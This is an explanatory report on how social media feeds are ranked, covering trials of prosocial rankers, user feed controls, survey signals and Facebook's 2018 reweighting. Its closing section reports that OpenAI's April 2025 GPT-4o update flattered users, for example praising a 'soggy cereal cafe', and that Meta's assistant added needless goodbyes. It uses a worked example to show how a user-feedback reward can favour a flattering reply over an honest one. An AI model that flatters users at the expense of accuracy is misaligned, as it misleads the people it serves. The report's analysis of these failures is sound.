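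The next table compares the trials. Each tested the new feed against the usual one, except the Bluesky trial, which tested it against the engagement feed.

| Trial | Use | Reported experience and mental health | Social outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brady and colleagues: diversified feed | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing | More enjoyment after the election | More accurate view of how acceptable toxic posts are |
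| Stray and colleagues: five rankers | Mostly down on Facebook and Reddit, up on X | Slightly worse experience; no change in wellbeing | Slightly less polarization; no change in empathy or support for violence |
| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts moved down | No significant change | Less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not afterwards | Warmer feelings towards the other party |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues: toxic posts hidden | No shift to phones | More anxiety, depression and loneliness | No sign of a more benign view of society |

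A company that used only one measure could easily choose the wrong feed. If X had judged the five rankers by active time, *Challenging Stereotypes* would have come second, even though its users reported a worse experience and were not significantly less polarized. A company that cared only about polarization might have picked *Add News*, which had the worst effect on reported experience. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did best overall. It reduced polarization and increased time on X without significantly worsening users' experience, but those users spent less time on Facebook and Reddit.

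### Who may choose the goal

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm designed to shift people's attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions. They say their aim is to make conflict constructive, "not to eliminate conflict or enforce consensus". They took their measures of hostility, empathy and support for violence from earlier research, and they chose three of the rankers through an open competition. Defenders of such feeds can also point out that no ranking is neutral, and that X's staff set their weights without an open competition.

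But academics judged this competition, and neither voters nor users had a say. Even the goal of reducing polarization is disputable. Some people believe that the other party endangers the country and that their hostility toward it is justified. Others would object to a feed that made them like their own party less, and that kind of change may account for about half of the measured effect. People usually defend the goal by arguing that polarization leads to worse things, such as political violence. But the paper notes that researchers disagree about that link, and support for violence did not fall in this trial.

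Piccardi and colleagues defend their goal as bipartisan. Their eight features come from earlier research on threats to democracy, and the effects did not differ significantly by party. But the features include support for undemocratic candidates and biased evaluation of politicized facts. To detect these, a classifier has to label some candidates as undemocratic and some readings of the facts as biased, and partisans disagree about which ones are. Developers who write principles for an AI assistant face the same difficulty.

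Brady told Kellogg Insight that his team was not making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself", only giving users a more equal voice. This is true of the rule against super-posters, which depends on how often someone posts, but not of the rules that demoted toxic posts and promoted constructive ones. The team had first called its feed "representative", and the referees objected that a random sample of posts would be more representative than one selected for civility. The team agreed and changed the name.

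Letting people decide whether to use such a feed would address much of the objection. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms could label toxic posts and let each user decide whether to open them. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building feeds that Bluesky users will be able to choose and customise. Users who chose such a feed would be stating a preference for the researchers' goal. But the people who choose a feed designed to reduce hostility may be the ones who need it least. The trials assigned feeds at random, so they can't show how much such a feed would help the people who choose it.

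## Giving users control of their own feeds

A feed control lets users choose the goal of their feed. It helps them only if they use it, it changes what they see, they prefer the result, and they keep using it after the novelty wears off. A control can meet some of these conditions and not others, and most studies cover only one or two. The best evidence is on whether users prefer the result. People who answer detailed questions about the feed they want tend to prefer the resulting feed to one built from their own first description, at least on the same day. There is much less evidence that many people will make the effort to use a control, or that they will still be using it months later.

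### What platforms offer and what EU law requires

Platforms have long had buttons for rejecting a single post, such as "Not interested". More recently they have added controls for topics and written requests. YouTube began testing a home feed based on written prompts in late 2025. Instagram brought its personalisation tools to its main feed in June 2026, though they did not help people who wanted more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). That month Meta announced "Your Algo", a setting for controlling the Threads feed that builds on the "Dear Algo" feature from February (WebWire, *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads*). By October Meta was also asking Facebook users what they would rather see (Bell, 2026, *Don't like your Facebook feed?*).

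Elon Musk has promised that X users will be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok, X's AI assistant. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) mention this promise in *Bonsai* and warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that few people use and that change little, while still ranking posts as usual.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. The first platforms had to comply from August 2023. A chronological feed of followed accounts is one way to comply, but TikTok chose to show videos that are popular with people in general.

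The rule lets people opt out of having their tastes predicted, but platforms do not have to ask them what they want and may keep the profiled feed as the default. The opt-out also may not last. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to remember when Dutch users had chosen an unprofiled feed, because Facebook and Instagram kept switching them back to the profiled one.

### How many people use the controls

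In the 2023 trial on X, 24% of participants were already using the chronological tab, so a visible, one-tap control can attract a sizeable minority. Controls that require more effort seem to attract far fewer people. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, cite earlier research showing that people significantly underuse buttons such as "Not interested", partly because they can't see what the buttons do.

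The most detailed public figures are on the custom feeds that Bluesky users build for one another. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) covers 88,302 of these feeds, using data collected in January 2026. That is more than twice the 39,639 counted in *Bluesky* (2024). The 41,955 people who built them made up about 0.13% of the 31.8 million active accounts in the data.

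Most of the feeds have hardly any audience. Bluesky does not reveal who has opened or pinned a feed, so Zhou and colleagues counted the people who had "liked" it. About 44% of the feeds had no likes. The rest had a median of 3, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. The feeds had 1.32 million likes in total, so at most 4% of active accounts had liked one, assuming each like came from a different account. In the 2024 data, people who liked feeds liked about two each, which would make the share about 2%. These figures probably understate use, because many people may use a feed without liking it.

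Custom feeds may be rare because they are hard to build. Bluesky's own app has no tool for making them, though the company is testing an AI-assisted one outside the app. Most creators use outside tools that select posts by keyword, and some told Zhou and colleagues that they did not fully understand their own filters and avoided changing them. But this difficulty doesn't explain why the feeds have small audiences, because following someone else's feed takes no technical skill.

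A person who adopts a ready-made feed also hands control to its creator. Creators get little feedback or data about how people use their feeds, and nearly all of them are unpaid. Many set up a feed once and don't update it, so a subscriber whose interests change would usually have to find another feed.

### Whether a control changes the feed

The Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's feedback buttons in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), using data from 22,722 volunteers who installed its browser extension. The extension added a "Stop recommending" button to videos. Depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, nothing. The researchers then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected one. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations and removing a video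 from the watch history prevented 29%, but "Dislike" prevented only 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

The buttons therefore worked, but the two that let viewers most directly express an opinion about a video had very little effect. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. The researchers also counted a similar video as a failure even if the viewer had objected only to the particular one she rejected. The figures describe YouTube's system as it was four years ago.

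Buttons may have little effect because the feed also responds to so much other behaviour. One participant in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) found that she had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to undo the effect of watching one long video to the end. Others had learned to instruct the feed through their behaviour, by lingering on posts they wanted more of, following accounts whose names they did not care to remember, or talking loudly about a topic in the hope that the app was listening. A platform that records such behaviour as revealed preference is partly recording users' attempts to give instructions for which it offers no control.

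A control can have a much larger effect if it sets the ranking formula itself. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built 19 sliders, one for each basic value in Schwartz's scheme. A language model scores how strongly each post supports each value, from 0 to 6. The user sets a weight for each value between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more). A post's total score is a weighted sum like X's, except that the user chooses the weights, and they apply to the post's content rather than to predicted reactions.

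Suppose someone sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and power to −1, and leaves the other sliders at 0. The table shows how three invented posts would rank under these settings.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours raise money for a sick child | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6.5 |
| A photo of a sunset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A chief executive boasts about a takeover | 0 | 6 | 4 | −1 |

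The method doesn't distinguish a post that contradicts a value from one that doesn't express it, because both score 0. A post sneering at the fundraiser would therefore tie with the sunset post on caring. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues break ties by keeping X's original order, which might well put the sneering post first.

The researchers tested the method on people's own X feeds in single sessions. In the first study, 141 people completed a 57-question survey about their values. The researchers then re-ranked posts from each person's feed by one of their top values and asked them which of two unlabelled feeds contained more of that value. People picked the re-ranked feed over X's usual one in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Assuming people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised the difference about half the time.

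In the second study, 250 people set the sliders themselves and watched the feed change. They then tried to pick out their own ranking of new posts and succeeded in 63.4% of trials. By the same calculation, they actually recognised it only about a quarter of the time. People who had moved a single slider did better (72.6%) than those who had moved several (61.5%). Extra sliders let users express more preferences, but they can also make it harder to tell whether the feed reflects them.

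These studies measured recognition, and no participant reported whether they preferred the re-ranked feed. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the new order was almost unrelated to X's order (a rank correlation of 0.06). This shows only that the sliders changed the feed a great deal, since a random shuffle would also be unrelated to X's order. It does not establish Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' conclusion that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see.

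People's slider settings correlated only moderately with the values they had named as their own in the survey (0.39 on average), so what someone values in life is an imperfect guide to what they ask for in a feed. Kim and colleagues add that any fixed set of sliders reflects its designers' judgement of what makes a good feed, and may steer people towards values they would not have named themselves.

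### How an interview becomes a feed

Asking people to describe a feed in their own words avoids a fixed list, but they tend to leave things out. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, built an AI interviewer to find the gaps. It asks one question at a time, with examples, and works through three subjects:

- **Purpose:** what a post in this feed should do for the reader, such as teach her something or help her relax.
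- **Topics:** what belongs in the feed, including borderline cases she may not have thought of.
- **Qualities:** the tone, style and emotional effect that she likes or wants to avoid.

After each answer, the user marks the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. The interviewer moves on when it judges that it has covered the subject. A language model then turns the conversation into a long set of instructions. For example, one person had asked for "unbiased news" from reliable sources. The instructions produced from the interview specified news about the United States, calm wording, brief context and a link to the source. They also described which posts should score near 1 and which should score 0.

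The system builds the feed in two passes. It first searches at least 10,000 Bluesky posts for any that might be relevant, then scores those against the full instructions and sorts them by score. The researchers separated the two steps because a single pass gave high scores to off-topic posts that had the right tone. The system does not use likes, reposts or the age of a post.

The experiment had 400 participants, all in the United States. Each first wrote a short description of a feed they would like, which served as the baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to either the interview or a second written form. The form covered much the same points as the interview, including the feed's purpose, its topics, how the participant wanted to feel and what to avoid. Finally, participants saw their baseline feed and new feed side by side, without labels, rated the top 20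 posts in each, and said which feed they preferred.

| Compared with the feed from the first description | After the interview | After the written form |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the new feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the first feed | 29% | 28% |

People significantly preferred the feed based on the interview to the one based on their first description (p = 0.004), while the form showed no significant advantage over the first description (p = 0.53). People also preferred the interview feed to the form feed when the two were compared directly, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.028). Those who had done the interview liked 56% of the posts in their new feed, up from 50% in their first one, and disliked 22%, down from 28%.

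This suggests that people need specific questions more than reminders to be thorough. One participant asked for news and scores from "different sports", and his first feed was mostly about soccer. When the interviewer asked which leagues he meant, he named three American ones and a mixed martial arts organisation. Another wanted news of "my community" but had not said where she lived. Both knew these details but left them out when given a general instruction to describe their topics. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, asking people what they wanted and what they would ideally want produced different recommendations, whereas here the request stayed much the same and the difference came from how people were asked.

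Some of the interview's benefit may have come from a language model's writing rather than from the questions. The interview ended with a model writing detailed scoring instructions, whereas the system used the form answers as people had typed them. To separate the two effects, researchers could have a model expand the form answers in the same style without asking the user anything.

The interview also changed how people judged posts. Everyone wrote the first description before the random assignment, so the first feeds should have been equally good in both groups. But interviewed people rated the posts in their first feed lower than people who had filled in the form did. The gap (0.31 on the statistical model's scale) was larger than the improvement from the first feed to the interview feed (0.25), so interviewed people rated their improved feeds no higher than the other group rated its first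 feeds. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more exacting. The first feed may also have looked worse next to a better one. Either way, people can prefer a new feed without being more satisfied overall than people who were never interviewed.

Some of the 29% who preferred their first feed complained that the interview had made the new one too narrow. The new feed was repetitive, or it required combinations of qualities that few posts had, and the system filled the gaps with irrelevant material. The interviewer did not know which posts were available, so it could lead participants to expect a feed that Bluesky could not supply. Participants also often copied the interviewer's suggestions into their answers, so it shaped some of the preferences it recorded.

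The experiment compared two ways of *stating* a preference. It did not include an engagement-ranked feed, so it can't show whether people would prefer an interview feed to the one they normally use. It took about 40 minutes and used a fixed collection of posts, so it did not test whether anyone would return to the new feed the next day.

### Whether people keep using the feeds they describe

Three studies followed people for longer in feeds with fresh posts, but two of them were very small. El Malki and colleagues had 15 Bluesky users build feeds with a tool called Bonsai and use them for a median of 11 days. Users describe a feed in a sentence or two, and a language model suggests sources and lists of what to include and what to limit, which they can edit. The model then scores new posts against those lists, and users decide how much relevance, recency and popularity affect the ranking.

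Getting started with Bonsai was easy, and participants liked being able to remove posts that keyword filters had missed, such as political posts from researchers they followed for their science. One said she could now like or repost something without worrying that the algorithm would show her more like it. Others said they followed some colleagues on Bluesky out of politeness but did not want to read their posts. Bonsai let them keep following these colleagues without seeing their posts, which a chronological feed of followed accounts cannot do.

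After setup, four of the 15 participants put a lot of work into improving their feeds and found it worthwhile. Five made a few changes and stopped once the feed was good enough. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built a different one. Some preferences, such as a particular sense of humour, were hard to put into words. One participant wanted to see less about a war that upset them, but felt it was wrong to write this down. Another wanted more control but also wanted "to continue to be lazy". All but one of the participants were academics, and each received $50 for taking part, so the general public would probably be less persistent.

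In *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025), ten people compared three increasingly rich sets of feed controls. The richer sets did not always feel like more work, and it mattered more whether people could check what a control had done and fix it.

Barua and colleagues tried to reduce the effort of controlling a feed by having the system prompt the user. Their browser extension, Compass, works on YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. A user writes preferences such as "see more scientific fun facts", and while she watches, Compass occasionally asks whether a video fits them. It also suggests new preferences based on her behaviour. Compass inserts videos into her feed and removes others, and it imitates the behaviour of someone with her stated preferences so that YouTube's own algorithm learns them.

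For ten days, eight people used Compass, which prompted them to refine their preferences, and seven used a version without prompts, where they had to remember to do so themselves. People with prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the seven without prompts made only one refinement between them, an average of 0.14. Videos that users wanted to see made up 49% of the feed and 59% of viewing time with prompts, compared with 20% and 21% without.

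Part of that gap may come from how the preferences grew. Each time a user agreed that another kind of video also fitted, her preference became broader, so more of what YouTube showed her would count as wanted. The exact percentages also mean little with so few people. But participants almost entirely neglected the version without prompts, which is harder to explain away, especially since they were volunteers who knew the study was about controlling their feeds.

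The evidence on longer use comes from a feed with a much narrower purpose. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) describes a Bluesky feed that shows posts about academic papers from accounts the user follows, newest first. The feed launched in March 2025 and spread by word of mouth. Over the next six months, about 1,000 people used it on an average day without being paid to.

About half of the users hardly came back after the first week. The rest used the feed almost as much in week 16 as in week two. Greenwood and Garg's analysis makes this split look a little cleaner than it was, because they grouped people by total use, which put anyone who gave up early in the lowest group. They also left out people who had opened the feed five times or fewer. But the continued use is real, and it required almost no effort, since users had no preferences to write or maintain.

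Skygest, a feed of papers, is one tab among several on Bluesky, so a researcher can check it every morning and still spend the evening in an ordinary feed. Her regular use shows that she wants Skygest for some of her time online, but not that she would give up the other feeds for it.

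## How platforms combine survey answers with engagement

Few people use feed controls, so a platform that wants everyone's stated preferences has to estimate them. It can ask a random sample of users a one-line question about a single post, train a model to predict how any user would answer about any post, and add the prediction to the ranking score alongside predicted likes and replies. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest public account of this practice, based on a one-day workshop with 18 participants. Five of the seven platforms represented said they already used such surveys. Platforms that sent staff to the workshop are probably more interested in surveys than most, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the use of surveys in recommendation "far from pervasive".

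Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. Many of the workshop's findings come from unnamed platforms and lack sample sizes or margins of error. The public evidence is mostly leaked Facebook documents and companies' descriptions of their own successes.

### Why platforms rank by engagement

According to Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), executives care about engagement mainly because it helps retention, meaning that people keep coming back. He reports that, compared with chronological feeds, engagement-ranked feeds typically raise daily users by 1 to 9% and time spent by 10% or more. Twitter has kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which that group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The ranked feeds in such tests also use many rules about quality, so predicted engagement doesn't explain all of the difference.

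Engagement predicts retention better than it predicts quality. It records a user's immediate reaction, which can show whether a joke is funny but not whether a headline is true. Cunningham cites a finding that half of Facebook's most-seen posts about the US election in summer 2016 were misinformation. A leaked Facebook analysis from 2019 found that low-quality posts had higher predicted engagement.

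Such correlations can be misleading. Suppose quality and engagement are unrelated among all available posts, and the platform penalises low quality. A low-quality post then reaches people only if it is exceptionally engaging, so the low-quality posts people see tend to be more engaging than the high-quality ones. The workshop participants knew about this problem and still thought the negative relationship was real, especially for political and health content.

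Platforms add measures of quality to the ranking score, such as ratings by paid reviewers or the variety of people who engage with a post. Negative feedback also helps, although people give little of it. In a 2022 Facebook analysis, adding predicted dislikes to the ranking raised "worth your time" survey scores by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%.

Cunningham separates low-quality content from what he calls sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse and hyper-partisan politics. Removing clickbait tends to bring people back more often, but removing sensitive content often brings them back less, and users asked about such content are fairly positive. Platforms that demote it usually have other reasons, including advertisers, regulators and their own principles.

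### From a few answers to a ranking signal

**Sampling.** *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views. People click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, so at most one view in 10,000 produces an answer. But a random sample also reaches people who never tap anything, which is an advantage over likes and feed controls, since those come from a small minority of users.

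Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after someone has watched seven seconds or half the video, so it learns little about videos that people skip at once. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, surveyed people whether or not they had skipped the video. Workshop participants had found that answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differed greatly, and that it was hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales. "Worth your time" is a low standard, which may be why YouTube once offered four positive options ("good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding") and only one negative one.

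Platforms can weight survey answers to correct for groups that respond at different rates. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users. Forty heavy users answer, and 32 of them are satisfied. Ten light users answer, and five of them are satisfied. The raw satisfaction rate is 37 out of 50, or 74%. If each light user's answer counts four times as much, the estimate falls to 65%. Bakhshi and colleagues weight answers in this way by age, region, time on the platform and level of activity. The correction works only for traits the platform records. If annoyed people close the app instead of answering, and they resemble contented people in every recorded way, the estimate will still be too high.

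The platform then trains a model to predict survey answers. Bakhshi and colleagues counted "likely" and "very likely" as yes and the two negative options as no, and dropped neutral answers because including them made the model worse. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar model for a question about whether a video matched the viewer's interests. When the model labelled a video a match, it was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the company's earlier rule of thumb. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. Some of the remaining variation is noise that no model could predict, such as a viewer's mood.

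**Adding the prediction to the score.** A platform can give the prediction a weight in the score, but Bakhshi and colleagues used it only when the predicted probability of a yes was fairly high or fairly low. A video got a fixed bonus if that probability was above 0.76 and a penalty proportional to the shortfall if it was below 0.38. In between, its score didn't change. For example, if the bonus is 0.05 and the penalty is half the shortfall, a video at 0.80 gains 0.05, one at 0.60 keeps its score, and one at 0.20 loses 0.09. The researchers set the lower threshold so that people would answer "no" about roughly 60% of the videos below it, and accepted that the system would demote many others by mistake.

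### The pull back towards engagement

A survey signal can end up repeating what the platform already predicts. Cunningham found answers to most such questions highly correlated with engagement, and his essay gives a formula that shows why this matters. If every measure is in standard units, the best weight on a survey prediction for forecasting whether a post brings someone back is

weight = (ρₛ − γρₑ) / (1 − γ²)

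Here ρₛ is the correlation between the survey prediction and returning, ρₑ is the correlation between predicted engagement and returning, and γ is the correlation between the two predictions. Suppose ρₛ is 0.25 and ρₑ is 0.30. If the predictions overlap modestly (γ = 0.3), the survey prediction gets a weight of 0.18 and predicted engagement gets 0.25. If they overlap heavily (γ = 0.8), the survey's weight drops to 0.03 and engagement's rises to 0.28. The survey's weight drops because it then adds almost no information beyond predicted engagement, even though it is just as informative on its own.

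The usual design makes survey predictions overlap more with engagement. Both Meta models take existing engagement predictions as inputs, so they pick up mainly the part of people's answers that engagement can explain. At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues found that in ordinary training, behavioural data overwhelmed the much smaller number of survey answers, so they gave the answers a separate set of parameters. But they also validated their questionnaire by showing that satisfied viewers engaged more than usual and dissatisfied ones less. A question that revealed a large gap between satisfaction and behaviour would have failed that test.

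Bakhshi and colleagues report that answers to their own question shared little information with any engagement signal. This could mean that the answers contain new information, or only that they are very noisy. Better evidence that the answers are informative comes from a comparison of how much three questions improved a forecast of whether someone would return the next day. Asking "How likely or unlikely are you to return" for more posts like this one raised accuracy from 78% to 83%. Asking whether the video was worth the viewer's time, or matched their interests, made no significant difference.

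The successful question asks people to predict their own behaviour rather than say what they want. Someone who expects to return tomorrow for more gossip, but wishes she wouldn't, should truthfully answer "very likely". Ranking by her answer would help the platform retain her, but might not help her get what she wants on reflection.

Cunningham, a former Facebook employee, writes that platforms try several wordings of a survey question and keep one whose answers match their internal measures of bad content. They can then cite users' preferences when they demote that content. In his experience, people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time", so whether users appear to agree with the company can depend on the wording.

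Platforms can also correct the behavioural signal itself. Watch time is hard to compare across videos because twenty seconds may be all of one clip but a small part of another, and dividing by length favours short clips. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) describes a YouTube Shorts model that separates signs of preference from the effects of video length and a user's general habits. The model raised a measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%.

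### Facebook's 2018 change of weights

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive viewing, especially of video. He said this would be better for people's well-being and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

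Facebook scored "meaningful" interactions with an internal point system that gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. Multipliers then adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected. The table applies the points to two invented posts, without the multipliers.

| Interaction | Points each | Wedding photo | Points | Political quarrel | Points |
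|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 200 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 20 "love" | 100 | 20 "angry" | 100 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 5 | 150 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Total | | | 450 | | 1,320 |

The formula assumed that effort indicates meaning, but people also put effort into arguments.

By August 2018, tests showed that time spent had fallen, as predicted, while the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Researchers also found that content from close connections was more trustworthy and meaningful to users, but they concluded that the harm from emphasizing reshares and comments outweighed these benefits. An internal memo described misinformation, toxicity and violent content as "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

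The evidence on what users thought is mixed. Hagey and Horwitz report that in repeated surveys that summer, many users felt their feeds had got worse. In an internal test cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the change raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5% relative to a group without it. Another test, with 100,000 people and a six-month comparison group, found no difference in well-being, although improving it was the announced purpose of the change.

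These results could all be right. People kept on the old ranking still read posts from publishers who had adapted to the new one, so a comparison between the groups would miss any harm that reached both. There are signs that publishers did adapt. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised its share of negative posts from half to 80%, and BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Both had an interest in blaming Facebook, but Facebook's own researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

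Facebook revised the weights piecemeal. In spring 2020 it gave less weight to the comments and shares it predicted a post would get further down a chain of reshares, but only for civic and health posts. Zuckerberg was reluctant to go further if doing so would reduce interactions. In 2021 the company stopped boosting political posts for predicted comments and shares more generally.

Facebook took just as long to revise the weights of its emoji reactions. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that an emoji reaction counted as much as five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 Facebook cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Its data scientists then found that users got less misinformation and graphic violence and were no less active. In the invented example, cutting "angry" to zero takes only 100 points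 off the quarrel's score, because nearly all of that score comes from comments.

Mark Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to tap "angry" to show dislike, at a time when Facebook's ranking formula treated the tap as a reason to show more similar content. The tap's effect depended on the weight Facebook assigned to it, which users had no way of knowing.

### Short tests and long ones

Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it, and some then withhold it from a comparison group for 6 to 12 months. The two tests can give different results because people stop clicking on bad posts as soon as the posts disappear, but take many visits to learn that the app has become more worthwhile.

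Suppose removing clickbait immediately cuts each person's use by 2% but raises monthly user retention from 98% to 98.5%. A two-week test would show a loss of nearly 2%. Total use would return to what it would have been with clickbait after about four months, and would be about 4% higher after a year.

Cunningham and colleagues collect three published cases that fit this pattern:

- When YouTube switched in 2012 from maximising clicks to a combination of clicks and watch time, it reported fewer clicks at first and higher retention later.
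- When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group.
- Facebook removed many quality rules for a random group of users. After a month they saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

The Facebook case is the most persuasive, because it was a randomised comparison that ran for two years and became public through a leak and a journalist's book. YouTube's cases come from the company itself, which had an incentive to publicise changes where use recovered after an initial drop. Nobody has published a count of the changes after which use fell and never recovered.

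All three cases also concern clicks or quality, not what users said they wanted. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention. Bakhshi and colleagues have since provided some from a 14-day test, in which sessions per user rose by 0.030% (with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points), or about three extra sessions per 10,000. Taps on "Not interested" fell by 2.6%. Meta reports larger gains from its interest survey on Reels, including 5.2% more engagement. At Kuaishou, watch time rose by about half a percent in a seven-day test, and satisfied answers rose by 0.5 to 0.9%.

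No company in these tests had to give up engagement to satisfy users. That may be because modest adjustments can improve both, or because companies would rarely extend the trial of a survey signal that reduced use in the first two weeks. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks can't establish long-run value to users. A longer test might not establish it either if it measured only retention, since Facebook's 2018 formula mostly increased the number of daily users while the company's own researchers were warning about what those users saw.

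## Assistants trained on ratings and behaviour in live use

Developers train AI assistants on the preferences of ordinary users as well as paid raters. They collect users' thumbs-up and emoji reactions, their choices between two replies, and records of who keeps chatting or comes back the next day. OpenAI and Meta have both described the results of training models on such signals. Users responded well by each company's own measures, but the training also produced unwanted flattery from OpenAI's models and needless goodbyes from Meta's.

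### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. ChatGPT told one user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

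OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction a heavy weight. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

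Adding a new reward can weaken the effect of an old one, even when the old one stays the same. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model could give an honest reply or a flattering one.

| Reply | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total if thumbs have a weight of 0.2 | Total if thumbs have a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Flattering | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.76 | 2.40 |

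With the same thumbs data, training favours the honest reply when the weight on that data is below about 0.67 and the flattering reply when it is above. A developer who tested only low weights could easily conclude that the signal was harmless.

OpenAI's explanation therefore involves both user feedback and the weight given to it in training. The company says that this feedback can favour agreeable replies but is still useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who examined the update blamed excessive training on exchanges that users liked.

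It is unknown how much of the flattery came from the thumbs reward. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account compares the update with an otherwise identical one that lacked the reward. The reward was added in April, so it can't explain flattery in the late-March version that OpenAI restored. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the March version.

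Other user signals may have contributed. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. This training made the model more popular, but early versions trained heavily on user signals barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning.

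### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed questions without involving users, generally looked good. So did its A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their responses with everyone else's. But some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, even though sycophancy was against its published guidelines for models. Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022.

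The two accounts of the expert testing differ. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection.

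The reporting also cites four employees who said that users preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the return rate had become an important measure for the team. OpenAI's explanations don't mention it, and say only that the company weighed the testers' doubts against the "positive signals" from users and made the wrong call.

In this test, both in-the-moment ratings and revealed preferences favoured a version that OpenAI withdrew within days. In the two-selves model, return visits are better evidence of welfare than time spent, but only if the reflective self knows what a visit is worth. A user who is told that her poor business plan is brilliant may come back because she overestimates the value of the advice.

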